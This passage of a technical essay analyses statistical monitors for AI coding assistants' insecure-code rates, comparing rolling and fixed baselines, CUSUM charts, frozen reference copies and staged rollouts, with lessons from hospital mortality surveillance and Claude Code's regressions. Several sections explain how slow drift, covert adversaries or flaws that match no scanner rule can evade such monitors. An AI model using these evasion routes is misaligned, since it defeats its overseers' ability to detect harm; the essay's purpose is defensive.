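They then made one agent hostile, so that it sometimes replied with a planted phrase. They ran 100 replications each with no attack, a fast attack and a slow attack. Both attacks reached the same final strength. The rolling chart raised an alarm when the number was more than two, three or five standard deviations from the recent average. The fast attack caused a clear burst of alarms at all three settings. The slow attack caused fewer, and at five standard deviations its alarms were hardly distinguishable from those with no attack.

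These replications used a simple program that imitated how the agents pass answers on, because using a language model would have cost too much. The program's results resembled those of runs with GPT-4o-mini. A rolling baseline doesn't hide every slow attack. In some larger simulated networks, a slow attack made alarms 40% to 80% more frequent.

A rolling chart subtracts the recent average from each new observation and divides by the recent standard deviation. If every observation rises by the same amount, the average eventually rises by that amount too, and the subtraction cancels the change. Helm and colleagues prove that, after a lasting shift, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate once the window contains only post-shift observations. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same problem, although it keeps any evidence that accumulated while the shift was entering the window.

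How much this matters for a coding assistant after a sudden jump depends on its traffic. Suppose the operators estimate the normal rate from the last seven days and the true rate jumps to 3%. On the large service, the alarm comes after about 2.5 hours, before the baseline has moved much. The small team would need 5.2 days even with a fixed baseline. By then, most of its seven-day window would fall after the jump, the estimated normal rate would be about 2.5%, and the alarm might never come.

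A gradual rise can escape a rolling baseline on a service of any size. If the rate climbs steadily, the average of the last week lags it by only three or four days, so the monitor compares today's assistant with a version that is nearly as bad. *Expanding* baselines, which keep the original data and add older observations that caused no alarm, reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025) notes that expanding the baseline can make it more precise, but that a weak change can become part of the baseline if the monitor does not detect the change quickly.

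Helm and colleagues also prove that, against a rolling Shewhart chart, a sufficiently slow attack can keep the alarm rate arbitrarily close to the normal false-alarm rate, as long as the attack's total effect stays within a limit. The proof assumes that normal observations are independent and keep the same distribution, which the researchers acknowledge was untrue even in their simulation. It also assumes that an attack's effect is proportional to the number of planted answers and that there are enough hostile agents. They only conjecture the much broader claim that no monitor of any kind can tolerate all legitimate learning and also detect all hostile drift.

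The conflict is probably milder for insecure code than for the agents in this study. There were good reasons for those agents' answers to change, but there is rarely a good reason for an assistant to write more flaws in response to the same request. Most legitimate changes in its insecure-code rate come from changes in the requests or the scanner, and operators can measure both separately. A fixed baseline is therefore much more practical for insecure code.

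### What a fixed baseline guarantees

With a fixed baseline, operators can limit the total number of extra insecure outputs, no matter how the rise is spread over time. For example, if they want at most a 1% chance of any false alarm in a million outputs, they can use a mixture that starts at the first output and never resets.

In the gambling picture, the gambler divides one dollar equally among a million candidate rates above 1%. Raising an alarm when the balance reaches 100 dollars keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%.

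While there has been no alarm, the stake on every candidate is worth less than 100 dollars. Each stake began as a millionth of a dollar, so it has grown by a factor of less than 100 million. The stake on the candidate closest to the observed rate has grown the most. After t outputs, its growth on a logarithmic scale is about t times the information per output at the observed rate. With H for the planned number of outputs and α for the false-alarm chance, this gives

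t × information per output < ln(H/α) = ln(100,000,000) = 18.4

For an observed rate close to p0, the information per output is approximately

(observed rate − p0)² / (2 p0(1 − p0))

The excess is t times the difference between the observed rate and p0. Solving for it at t = H gives

excess = √(2 p0(1 − p0) H ln(H/α))

In the running example, this limit is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000,000 × 18.4) ≈ 600. If a million outputs pass without an alarm, at most about 10,600 were insecure, compared with the expected 10,000. The formula is approximate because it simplifies the information per output and ignores the small gaps between candidate rates. Using the exact information raises the limit from about 600 to about 610.

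| Planned outputs | Expected insecure outputs | Approximate limit on the excess | Excess as a share of the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 600 | 6% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000 | 2,030 | 2% |

The excess that can go undetected grows with the square root of the number of outputs, so over a longer period more insecure outputs can be missed, but the average rate has to stay closer to normal. The operators also don't need a million candidates. About 30 well-spaced ones would lower the limit for a million outputs to roughly 400.

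Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that a mixture test against a fixed reference rate limits the cumulative excess to roughly square-root order, even when the adversary adapts to the monitor.

A better statistic could not improve much on this. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies an adversary who knows how often the operators tolerate false alarms and chooses the size of the change accordingly. Damage, defined as the size of the change multiplied by the detection delay, can grow with the square root of the average run length, even against a CUSUM that knows the size of the change. That CUSUM is the best possible rule in their setting. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of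 a Covert Adversary* (2026), shows that the usual delay formula fails against such an adversary and that the delay can become comparable to the time between false alarms. Their examples use continuous measurements, so the exact constants do not carry over to 0/1 marks.

The limit of 600 depends on three conditions that are hard to meet:

- The operators have to stop or repair the assistant at the alarm. If they dismiss the alarm and restart the test, the assistant gets a new allowance.
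- They have to know the normal rate very precisely. If they set p0 to 1% and the true normal rate is 0.9%, the assistant can write 1,000 extra insecure outputs per million before its rate even exceeds p0.
- The marks have to be correct. With a scanner that has 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, the limit rises from 600 to about 1,900, even if the operators know both error rates exactly.

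### Comparing the assistant with a frozen copy

A fixed reference number becomes outdated when users ask for different things. Operators can avoid this by replaying requests through an earlier configuration continuously, not only after an alarm. They send a random sample of current requests to a frozen copy of the version they originally approved, and scan its answers together with the live assistant's. Changes in the requests or the scanner then affect both sets of answers.

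The best evidence for this approach comes from human evaluation of chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from a website where people compare two anonymous models. It used only pairs of models whose versions had not changed, yet for the same pair, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same people became harsher over time, and controlling for the prompts did not remove the trend. Subtracting each month's shift, as estimated from other unchanged models, reduced the average false trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A frozen copy could similarly help correct for drift in a model or person that judges code.

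The comparison slows detection because both sets of answers vary by chance. Only pairs in which exactly one answer is insecure help tell the two versions apart. If nothing has changed, the live assistant wrote the insecure answer in half of these pairs. If its rate has risen to 1.5% while the copy's is still 1%, it wrote about 60% of them. A CUSUM of these pairs with h = 13.8 needs about 27,000 comparisons to detect the difference, assuming that flaws in the two answers are independent. This is about twice the 12,600 outputs needed when the normal rate is known. At 1,000 comparisons a day, detection takes 27 days, during which the large service produces about 1,400 extra insecure outputs. Comparing every output would take less than three days but roughly double the computing cost.

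The copy has to include everything that affects the answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a provider that substitutes another model from one whose configuration drifts under an unchanged model name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes such drift in a hosted model with a fixed version. Between June and August, the model changed how often it reasoned before answering and began to refuse two questions. One of the study's measures of bias halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single summary score could have missed the change.

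A team that rents its model cannot be sure that its reference copy is frozen, while a team that runs the model itself can store the weights, system prompt, settings and serving software together. Even then, the copy may become a poor standard for requests that involve libraries released after the model was trained.

### Changing the baseline only after review

Operators will sometimes have to replace the baseline, for example after a planned change of model. If a person must approve each replacement, the baseline cannot absorb a rise automatically, but reviewers can still approve a series of small rises. If they accept any new baseline that is at most a tenth higher than the last, twelve approvals could raise the accepted rate of insecure code from 1% to 3.1%.

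Drug regulators call this problem *bio-creep*. A new drug that is slightly worse than the current one may pass a test that allows a small margin, and then become the standard for the next drug. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for medical software whose developer can propose any update, including harmful ones. Quality often declined under simple policies, such as comparing each update only with the version currently in use. Policies that tested updates against the previously approved versions, with limits on the error rate across the whole series, kept the decline under control and still approved most useful updates.

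Operators of a coding assistant should likewise compare a proposed baseline with every earlier one, especially the first. The frozen copy can help them decide whether to adopt the new baseline. Adopting it is reasonable if the copy's insecure-code rate has risen as much as the live assistant's, but would hide a real decline in security if only the live assistant's rate has risen.

Shi and colleagues also found that updating the baseline selectively worked better than always or never updating it. Across 15 combinations of detector and recording, the chance that a moment under attack scored higher than a normal one averaged 75.1% if they never updated the baseline and 75.9% if they always did. It reached 80.9% when they updated only where readings were persistently far above their original level. However, they decided whether to update after examining the whole recording, which a live monitor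 cannot do. The rule also did poorly on a set of chemical-process recordings, where updating improved only 5 of the 17 cases the rule selected.

### Running slow and fast charts together

No single chart is best for both sudden and gradual changes, so operators can run several. *MOSS* (2026), a framework for monitoring search and recommendation systems, uses two checks. One compares the current run with the last seven days to find sudden drops. The other compares the last seven days with the last 30 to find slow erosion that isn't visible in any single run. Using both is better than using a seven-day baseline alone, but both baselines roll forward, so a decline over many months would shift them almost equally and the checks could miss it.

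For insecure code, the slow chart should use the original baseline. A CUSUM for 3% can catch sudden jumps, while the mixture that never resets limits the total excess. Splitting the false-alarm allowance between the two barely delays the CUSUM. If the case mix is unstable, operators can add a chart with a rolling baseline to find abrupt changes, as long as it never replaces the fixed-baseline chart.

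Slow charts need a lot of traffic. Over three months, the large service scans about 912,000 outputs and expects 9,125 insecure ones. A rate of only 1.05% would put the total five standard deviations above that. The small team scans about 18,000 outputs, and its rate would have to average nearly 1.4% to stand out as clearly. A small team therefore gets more from frequent probe prompts, since it can send as many as it likes, than from a slow chart of its own traffic.

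### Attacks that leave the count normal

All these defences rely on the scanner's results, and someone who can alter the assistant may also be able to alter the scanner. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a check for model judges in which operators keep a fixed set of human-labelled examples and regularly have the current judge rescore them. The assistant cannot affect these examples, so a shift in their scores must come from the judge.

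In Li's tests, the method detected an unannounced change of judge model in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the monitored system. It correctly identified a stricter judging prompt as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Repeating an ordinary statistical test on recent scores, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. But Li's method doesn't protect against someone falsifying the records after the judge has scored the code, or making the scanner treat the labelled examples differently from live output. Operators need a separate team or system to rescan a random sample of the original code.

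The scanner may also miss the new flaws. If an intruder replaces detectable flaws with ones that match no rule, the measured rate can fall while the code becomes more dangerous. Comparison with a frozen copy doesn't reveal this when the same scanner checks both versions, but human review of a random sample might.

Finally, an intruder may need only a few severe flaws in code for chosen targets. In a million outputs at the normal rate, the number of insecure ones varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, so ten more would not be noticeable in any chart of the total, but they could be enough to compromise ten organisations. Operators have to protect such targets in other ways, such as restricting who can change the assistant, logging every change, and having security experts review code for sensitive systems before it runs.

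## What quality control in factories, hospitals and software has shown

Most of the delays and false-alarm rates given so far come from formulas or simulations, which don't show what happens when people run a monitor for years and act on its alarms. Researchers and health regulators in England have done this with CUSUMs of hospital deaths since 2007, and two randomised trials have tested whether control charts make surgery safer. None of this work concerned insecure code, but it used similar monitors.

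### Calibration in factories

Factory engineers use a control chart in two phases. In the calibration phase, they calculate the chart's limits from measurements of a process that seems to be running normally. In the monitoring phase, they compare new measurements with those limits. *On the design of control charts with guaranteed conditional performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) gives the standard calibration sample as 20 to 40 groups of about five items, or 100 to 200 measurements.

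This is too few because the false-alarm rate then depends heavily on which sample an engineer happens to calibrate on, as Gandy and Kvaløy found. An older recommendation of about 300 single measurements makes the charts behave correctly only on average across engineers. For any one engineer, Does and colleagues call that number insufficient "by a wide margin", and they cite work that puts the requirement at several thousand for charts of a process's variability. They also prefer to widen the limits until most engineers get at least the intended run length. Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) note in a review that many evaluations of control charts assume the normal values are known, although estimating them changes how a chart performs.

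Abnormal samples in the calibration phase also distort the limits. To reduce this distortion, statisticians use robust estimators, which give extreme values less influence. The large service in the running example could use the median of its daily counts instead of the mean, so that one or two bad days during calibration would barely change its estimate of the normal rate.

Like Axelsson, Does and colleagues warn that too many false alarms can lead staff to ignore a chart, but they don't measure how often this happens. Similarly, the evidence that the CUSUM works better than batch percentages for rare defects comes from calculated run lengths, not from production-line records. This research is therefore a good guide to setting up a monitor, but it gives little evidence on what people do after an alarm.

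### Bristol and Shipman in hindsight

Two British scandals led statisticians to ask whether a chart would have raised an alarm in time. In one, infants died after heart surgery at Bristol Royal Infirmary. In the other, Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients between 1975 and 1998.

Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test to the old records on Bristol and Shipman. With reasonable alarm limits, the test could have flagged Bristol after the 1991 national figures on heart surgery were published. It could have flagged Shipman in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and the death rate used for comparison.

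According to *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004), a woman whom Shipman killed in January 1986 was the 65th of his 260 confirmed or probable victims. An alarm at the end of 1985 would therefore have come before almost 200 of the deaths, while one in 1997 would have come only about a year before his arrest. An alarm in 1985 was possible only in theory, because nobody was collecting death rates for individual family doctors at the time.

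A chart that detects a murderous doctor is of limited use if it also flags hundreds of innocent ones. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) applied CUSUM charts to deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Charts set to detect a rise of two standard deviations in the death rate flagged 33 doctors, including the murderer Harold Shipman. Charts set to detect a rise of four standard deviations flagged Shipman and 11 others. If the same shares held for the roughly 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, the two settings would flag about 860 and 290 innocent doctors.

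In all these analyses, the researchers already knew which doctor was guilty when they chose the data, the comparison and the limits. Someone setting up a chart in 1985 would have had to make the same choices without knowing what to look for.

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* is a fairer test, because it did not start from a known scandal. It re-ran a sequential test on 23,020 heart bypass operations in Massachusetts, and the test raised alerts in 6 of 83 hospital-years. The state's public reports had identified 5. But both methods used deaths within 30 days of surgery, so the similar totals don't show that either identified bad care.

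### England's hospital mortality alerts

Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have run a live system that monitors deaths at every general hospital trust in England (a trust runs one or more hospitals). Every month, the system updates a separate CUSUM for each of 122 diagnoses and procedures at each trust. It scores each death against a prediction based on the patient's age, sex, other illnesses and several more factors. The threshold gives each CUSUM a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year.

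That is strict for one chart, but about 135 trusts with 122 charts each make more than 16,000 charts, which should produce 16 or 17 false alarms a year. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) estimates that chance could explain up to 49 of the 255 alerts (19%) over almost three years. On that estimate, at least four in five alerts had some other cause, though it could be a recording error or an unusual group of patients rather than bad care.

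The national regulator ran a second system with even more charts, potentially around 200,000, according to Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2011) in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*. Together, the charts raised about 30 alerts a quarter. With so many charts, the regulator accepted some false alarms but aimed to keep them below 10% of all alerts, a proportion that statisticians call the *false discovery rate*. The exact method moves the threshold as the data change, which is hard to justify to the public, so the regulator used a fixed threshold that gave similar results. Operators who monitor hundreds of customers or libraries separately could use the same approach.

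Another problem was that death rates varied more than chance alone would produce, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. It becomes a bigger problem as counts grow. The large service expects 700 insecure outputs a week, with a standard deviation of about 26 from chance. If the true rate also varies from week to week by a tenth of its value for harmless reasons, the standard deviation rises to about 75. A chart whose upper limit allows only for chance would then raise a false alarm roughly one week in seven. Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate the extra variation from past data and widen the limits to include it. They leave extreme values out of that estimate or move them closer to the rest, because otherwise the worst hospitals would widen the limits and be harder to detect.

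They also use different charts to compare each hospital with its own past, the average hospital, and a level that is only just tolerable. For a coding assistant, the last of these charts could provide the separate check that the initial rate of insecure code is acceptable.

### What investigators found

When either system raises an alert, the regulator's analysts first check whether how a hospital records its data, or an unusual mix of patients, could explain the deaths. If not, they ask the trust for an explanation, and the trust usually has clinicians review the case notes. Between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator pursued 42 of 85 alerts beyond the initial check.

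Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, examined the regulator's files on 204 of the Imperial alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator had pursued 154 of them. In hospitals, "coding" means how staff record diagnoses, which affects the predicted number of deaths.

| Trust's explanation | Share of the 154 pursued alerts |
|---|---|
| Problems in care | 33% |
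| Problems in both care and coding | 36% |
| Coding only | 14% |
| Nothing to improve | 11% |
| Unusual mix of patients | 2% |
| No review, or no cause given | 4% |

Trusts found something to improve in their care in 69% of these cases, and in 25% they thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Probably fewer than 69% of the alerts were right, because clinicians who read the notes of two dozen patients will often find something to improve even without an alert. Cecil and colleagues had no reviews from hospitals without alerts for comparison.

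For its annual inspections, the regulator selected some trusts using many kinds of data, rather than CUSUMs, and others at random as a comparison. In 2006, inspectors rejected a trust's claim to meet a standard in 26% of the targeted checks and 13% of the random ones, so half the problems they found in the targeted group would have turned up in a random group. Reviewers investigating an alarm about a coding assistant need a similar comparison, so they should receive outputs from before and after the suspected change, mixed together and without dates.

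*An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) examined five of the 11 other doctors flagged alongside Shipman. Their patients had died at rates 45% to 139% above what age and sex predicted. Two experienced doctors read the records of 153 of the dead patients and found no evidence of poor care. The rates were probably high because the five doctors looked after many nursing-home residents. More than a third of the deaths among their patients occurred in nursing homes, compared with about a tenth nationally. The charts could not adjust for this because the patient register did not record who lived in a nursing home.

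The hospital system's risk model used many more facts about each patient, which probably explains part of the difference. The system was also designed to detect lapses in care, which are far more common than murder. Operators of a coding assistant will similarly find that fewer of their alarms have a real cause if they are looking for sabotage than if they are looking for any harmful change.

The inquiry into the five doctors was slow and expensive, and for 39 of the 153 patients, the file contained too little for either reviewer to tell whether the death certificate was justified. An investigator who has an insecure output but not the system prompt, settings or files that led to it would have the same difficulty.

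An innocent explanation for an alarm also needs evidence. Billett and colleagues caution that care in nursing homes can be poor, so a large number of residents doesn't by itself make a high death rate acceptable. At Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust that became a national scandal, both alert systems had been raising alarms since mid-2007. The trust repeatedly blamed its clinical coding. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths and many organisational failures. A team that attributes an alarm to a surge in requests for C programs should have to show that the old version of the assistant does equally badly on the same requests.

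Repeated alarms may be weaker evidence of a problem than single ones. Cecil and colleagues found problems in care behind 75% of single alerts but only 52% of groups of repeated ones, though the difference is uncertain because there were only 27 such groups. Wrong predictions could explain it. If the prediction for one hospital is wrong, that hospital's chart will keep raising alarms until somebody corrects the prediction.

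### Whether monitoring improves outcomes

Cecil and colleagues followed 172 Imperial alerts and found that the risk of death, relative to the predicted risk, rose by about 5% a month in the year before an alert and fell by 61% in the nine months after it.

Most of this fall came too early for the alerts to have caused it. The patient groups averaged 3.77 deaths a month in the three months before an alert, compared with 1.99 expected, and 2.49 in the three months after, compared with 1.93 expected. Deaths fell from 89% to 29% above the expected number, but hospitals typically received the letter only about three months after the chart crossed its threshold. The researchers suggest that some hospitals had noticed the problem themselves, or that the fall was partly *regression to the mean*. A chart raises an alarm after an unusually bad stretch, so the next stretch is usually better even if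 nobody does anything.

The same effect occurs with a CUSUM of insecure code. In the running example, a false alarm typically follows a run of outputs in which about 3% were insecure by chance. The measured rate then returns to 1% without any repair. Operators who changed something after the alarm could easily conclude that their change caused the fall, even though there was no problem to fix.

Randomised trials avoid this mistake because chance affects both groups equally. In *Effect of monitoring surgical outcomes using control charts* (Duclos, Chollet and colleagues, 2020), 20 French surgical departments received quarterly control charts of deaths, intensive-care stays, repeat operations and severe complications, while 20 others carried on as usual. Staff displayed the charts in the operating room and discussed them in team meetings, and two trained colleagues in each department led the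 work.

The trial covered 155,362 patients, and about 11% had at least one of these serious events. In the departments with charts, the risk fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the change in the other departments, or one event avoided for every 114 patients. Departments that followed the programme more closely improved more. The charts were introduced along with training and meetings, so their separate effect is unknown, and departments had volunteered to take part. Still, the trial is the best evidence that control charts can make care safer.

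*Early recognition and response to increases in surgical site infections* (Baker, Ilieş and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial that added weekly control charts to the usual monitoring of infections after surgery in 29 American hospitals, which started using the charts in random order. The charts led to 74 formal investigations, compared with 24 from the usual methods, and detected many more infections in which reviewers identified several lapses in good practice. But the infection rate did not fall. It was 0.87 per 100 operations with the charts and 0.79 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

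The American charts therefore revealed more problems but did not prevent more infections. One possible reason is that the French teams saw their own results and planned their own changes, whereas in the American trial outside specialists assessed the signals first. This is only a guess, since the trials also measured different outcomes. In *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2025) studied training in control charts for English hospitals and found that chart use rose in both trained and untrained hospitals. They conclude that researchers still need to link the charts to safer care.

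### How Claude Code's problems came to light

Anthropic's account of the decline in Claude Code shows how long it took to reverse three harmful changes without an effective alarm.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Bug that kept clearing old reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Limit on text length in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

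The lower reasoning effort lasted longest partly because it was deliberate. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much faster answers, and the company thought this a good trade until users objected. A monitor could have measured the loss in quality, but a person would still have had to decide whether to accept it.

The caching bug was a failure of detection, and staff needed more than a week to find its cause. At first they could not reproduce the complaints through their own use of the product or their evaluations, and an unrelated display change hid the bug in most command-line sessions. User reports eventually led Anthropic to the problems. The company now plans to have more staff use the exact version that the public receives.

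A 3% drop is also hard to detect in an evaluation of ordinary size. Suppose the assistant normally fails 20% of its test tasks and a change raises this to 23%. If each version attempts 500 tasks, the difference between their failure rates has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the evaluation would usually miss the change. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the error somewhat. A CUSUM with a threshold that allows one false alarm per 100,000 tasks would take about 4,240 tasks to detect the rise, or about 6,600 if the 3% was a relative drop, from 80% success to 77.6%.

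Running more evaluations raises the risk of a false alarm. If a team compared two equally good versions on 20 evaluations of 500 tasks each, two or more evaluations would typically show a drop of at least three points by chance. Anthropic's drop came from a single evaluation but affected both models tested, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The company does not say how many tasks the evaluation included.

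Anthropic published no measure of security, so any estimate of how a monitor for insecure code would have performed has to use invented rates. This example assumes that the line in the system prompt raised the large service's insecure-code rate from 1% to 1.15%, the same proportional increase as the assumed rise in failures. A CUSUM designed for that increase would take about 127,000 outputs, or 13 days, to detect it, but Anthropic removed the line after four days.

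How quickly a chart detected the caching bug would depend on how the operators had divided the traffic. If 5% of outputs came from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and the insecure-code rate tripled in those sessions, the overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.1%. A chart of all outputs would need about 280,000 outputs, or four weeks of traffic, to raise an alarm, but the bug lasted 15 days. A chart of only the previously idle sessions would raise an alarm after about two days, but operators would have to decide to monitor those sessions separately before they knew about the bug.

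### Comparing versions during a gradual release

Anthropic has promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could make Claude Code less capable. In a gradual rollout, a small share of users receives the new version while the rest keep the old one. If the operators choose these users at random, they can use the old version for comparison as they would a frozen copy, because changes in the requests or the scanner affect both groups.

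The comparison can be very simple. Suppose that 5% of the large service's outputs come from the new version. If the two versions are equally safe, the new one produces 5% of the insecure outputs. If its insecure-code rate is 3% instead of 1%, its share is

0.05 × 3% / (0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 1%) = 13.6%

A CUSUM can therefore be run on insecure outputs alone, to test whether the new version's share of them has risen from 5% to 13.6%. With h = 13.8, it needs about 250 insecure outputs, which take 2.3 days to collect. The new version produces about 1,150 outputs in that time, slightly more than the 1,050 that a CUSUM needs when the normal rate is known exactly.

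A gradual release reduces the number of extra insecure outputs produced after the alarm, while people are deciding what to do. If the operators of the large service need a day to respond, a version that everybody uses produces 200 extra insecure outputs during that day, compared with 10 for a version with 5% of the traffic. A gradual release doesn't reduce the number produced before the alarm, because the monitor still needs about as many outputs from the new version to detect the rise. It also takes longer to collect them.

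Releasing changes to random groups of users also helps when several changes overlap, as they did in Claude Code. If each change had gone to its own random group, the operators could have compared users with and without it, whatever else was changing.

Operators using this method have to assign whole users or sessions to a single version, because an assistant that switches versions during a session may carry over old mistakes. They still have to count repeated flaws only once. The release also has to last long enough for the problem to appear. For example, a trial that used only fresh sessions would have missed the caching bug.

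Low traffic is the main limit on how quickly the small team can detect a rise. With 5% of its users on the new version, it would need almost four months to detect a threefold rise. Splitting users evenly would cut this to about four weeks but expose half of them to the worse version. Such a team should run probe prompts on the new version before releasing it.

### What carries over to coding assistants

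Coding assistants produce data much faster than hospitals. The patient groups in Cecil and colleagues' study had about 46 admissions and two expected deaths a month. The small team in the running example expects two insecure outputs a day, and the large service expects 100. A chart that needs months to raise an alarm in a hospital can do so within days or hours for an assistant. However, the large service also has to allow for harmless variation that a hospital chart would not detect.

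Marks on code also arrive much sooner than hospital data but are less reliable. Hospitals are rarely wrong about whether a patient has died, but the data take months to reach the chart. A scanner can mark code within seconds, but it misses many flaws and flags secure code. Anyone relying on hospital evidence about detection would therefore overestimate both the accuracy of the marks and the time to an alarm.

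Patients in different hospitals have different doctors, so their outcomes are more independent than those of an assistant's users, who may all depend on the same system prompt. A new problem in hospitals usually starts in one place, but one bad edit to the prompt can affect every user within an hour. Such a change is more dangerous but also easier to detect, because it is sudden and appears throughout the traffic. The English systems can compare one hospital with more than a hundred others. An assistant's operators have little to compare it with except its own earlier versions, which is another reason to keep a frozen copy.

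The greatest practical advantage that operators of AI coding assistants have over hospitals is the ability to roll back. A hospital with too many deaths has to find the cause before it can remove it, and it cannot return to an earlier way of working. In the Imperial system, the regulator typically closed a case 23 weeks after the alert letter. An assistant's operators can often restore the previous configuration before looking for the cause, as long as they have kept that configuration and the provider still offers the old model.

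Rolling back sooner prevents far more insecure code than lowering the alarm threshold, even when easy rollbacks make each false alarm less harmful. In the running example, lowering the threshold until false alarms are ten times as frequent would prevent only about four insecure outputs per change at the large service, while rolling back a day earlier would prevent 200. Operators should therefore keep the high threshold and agree in advance who may roll the assistant back at night or during a weekend.

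The insecure-code rate also falls after a false alarm, so a fall after a rollback does not prove that the new version was at fault. Operators can check by replaying the same stored requests through both versions before they release the change again.
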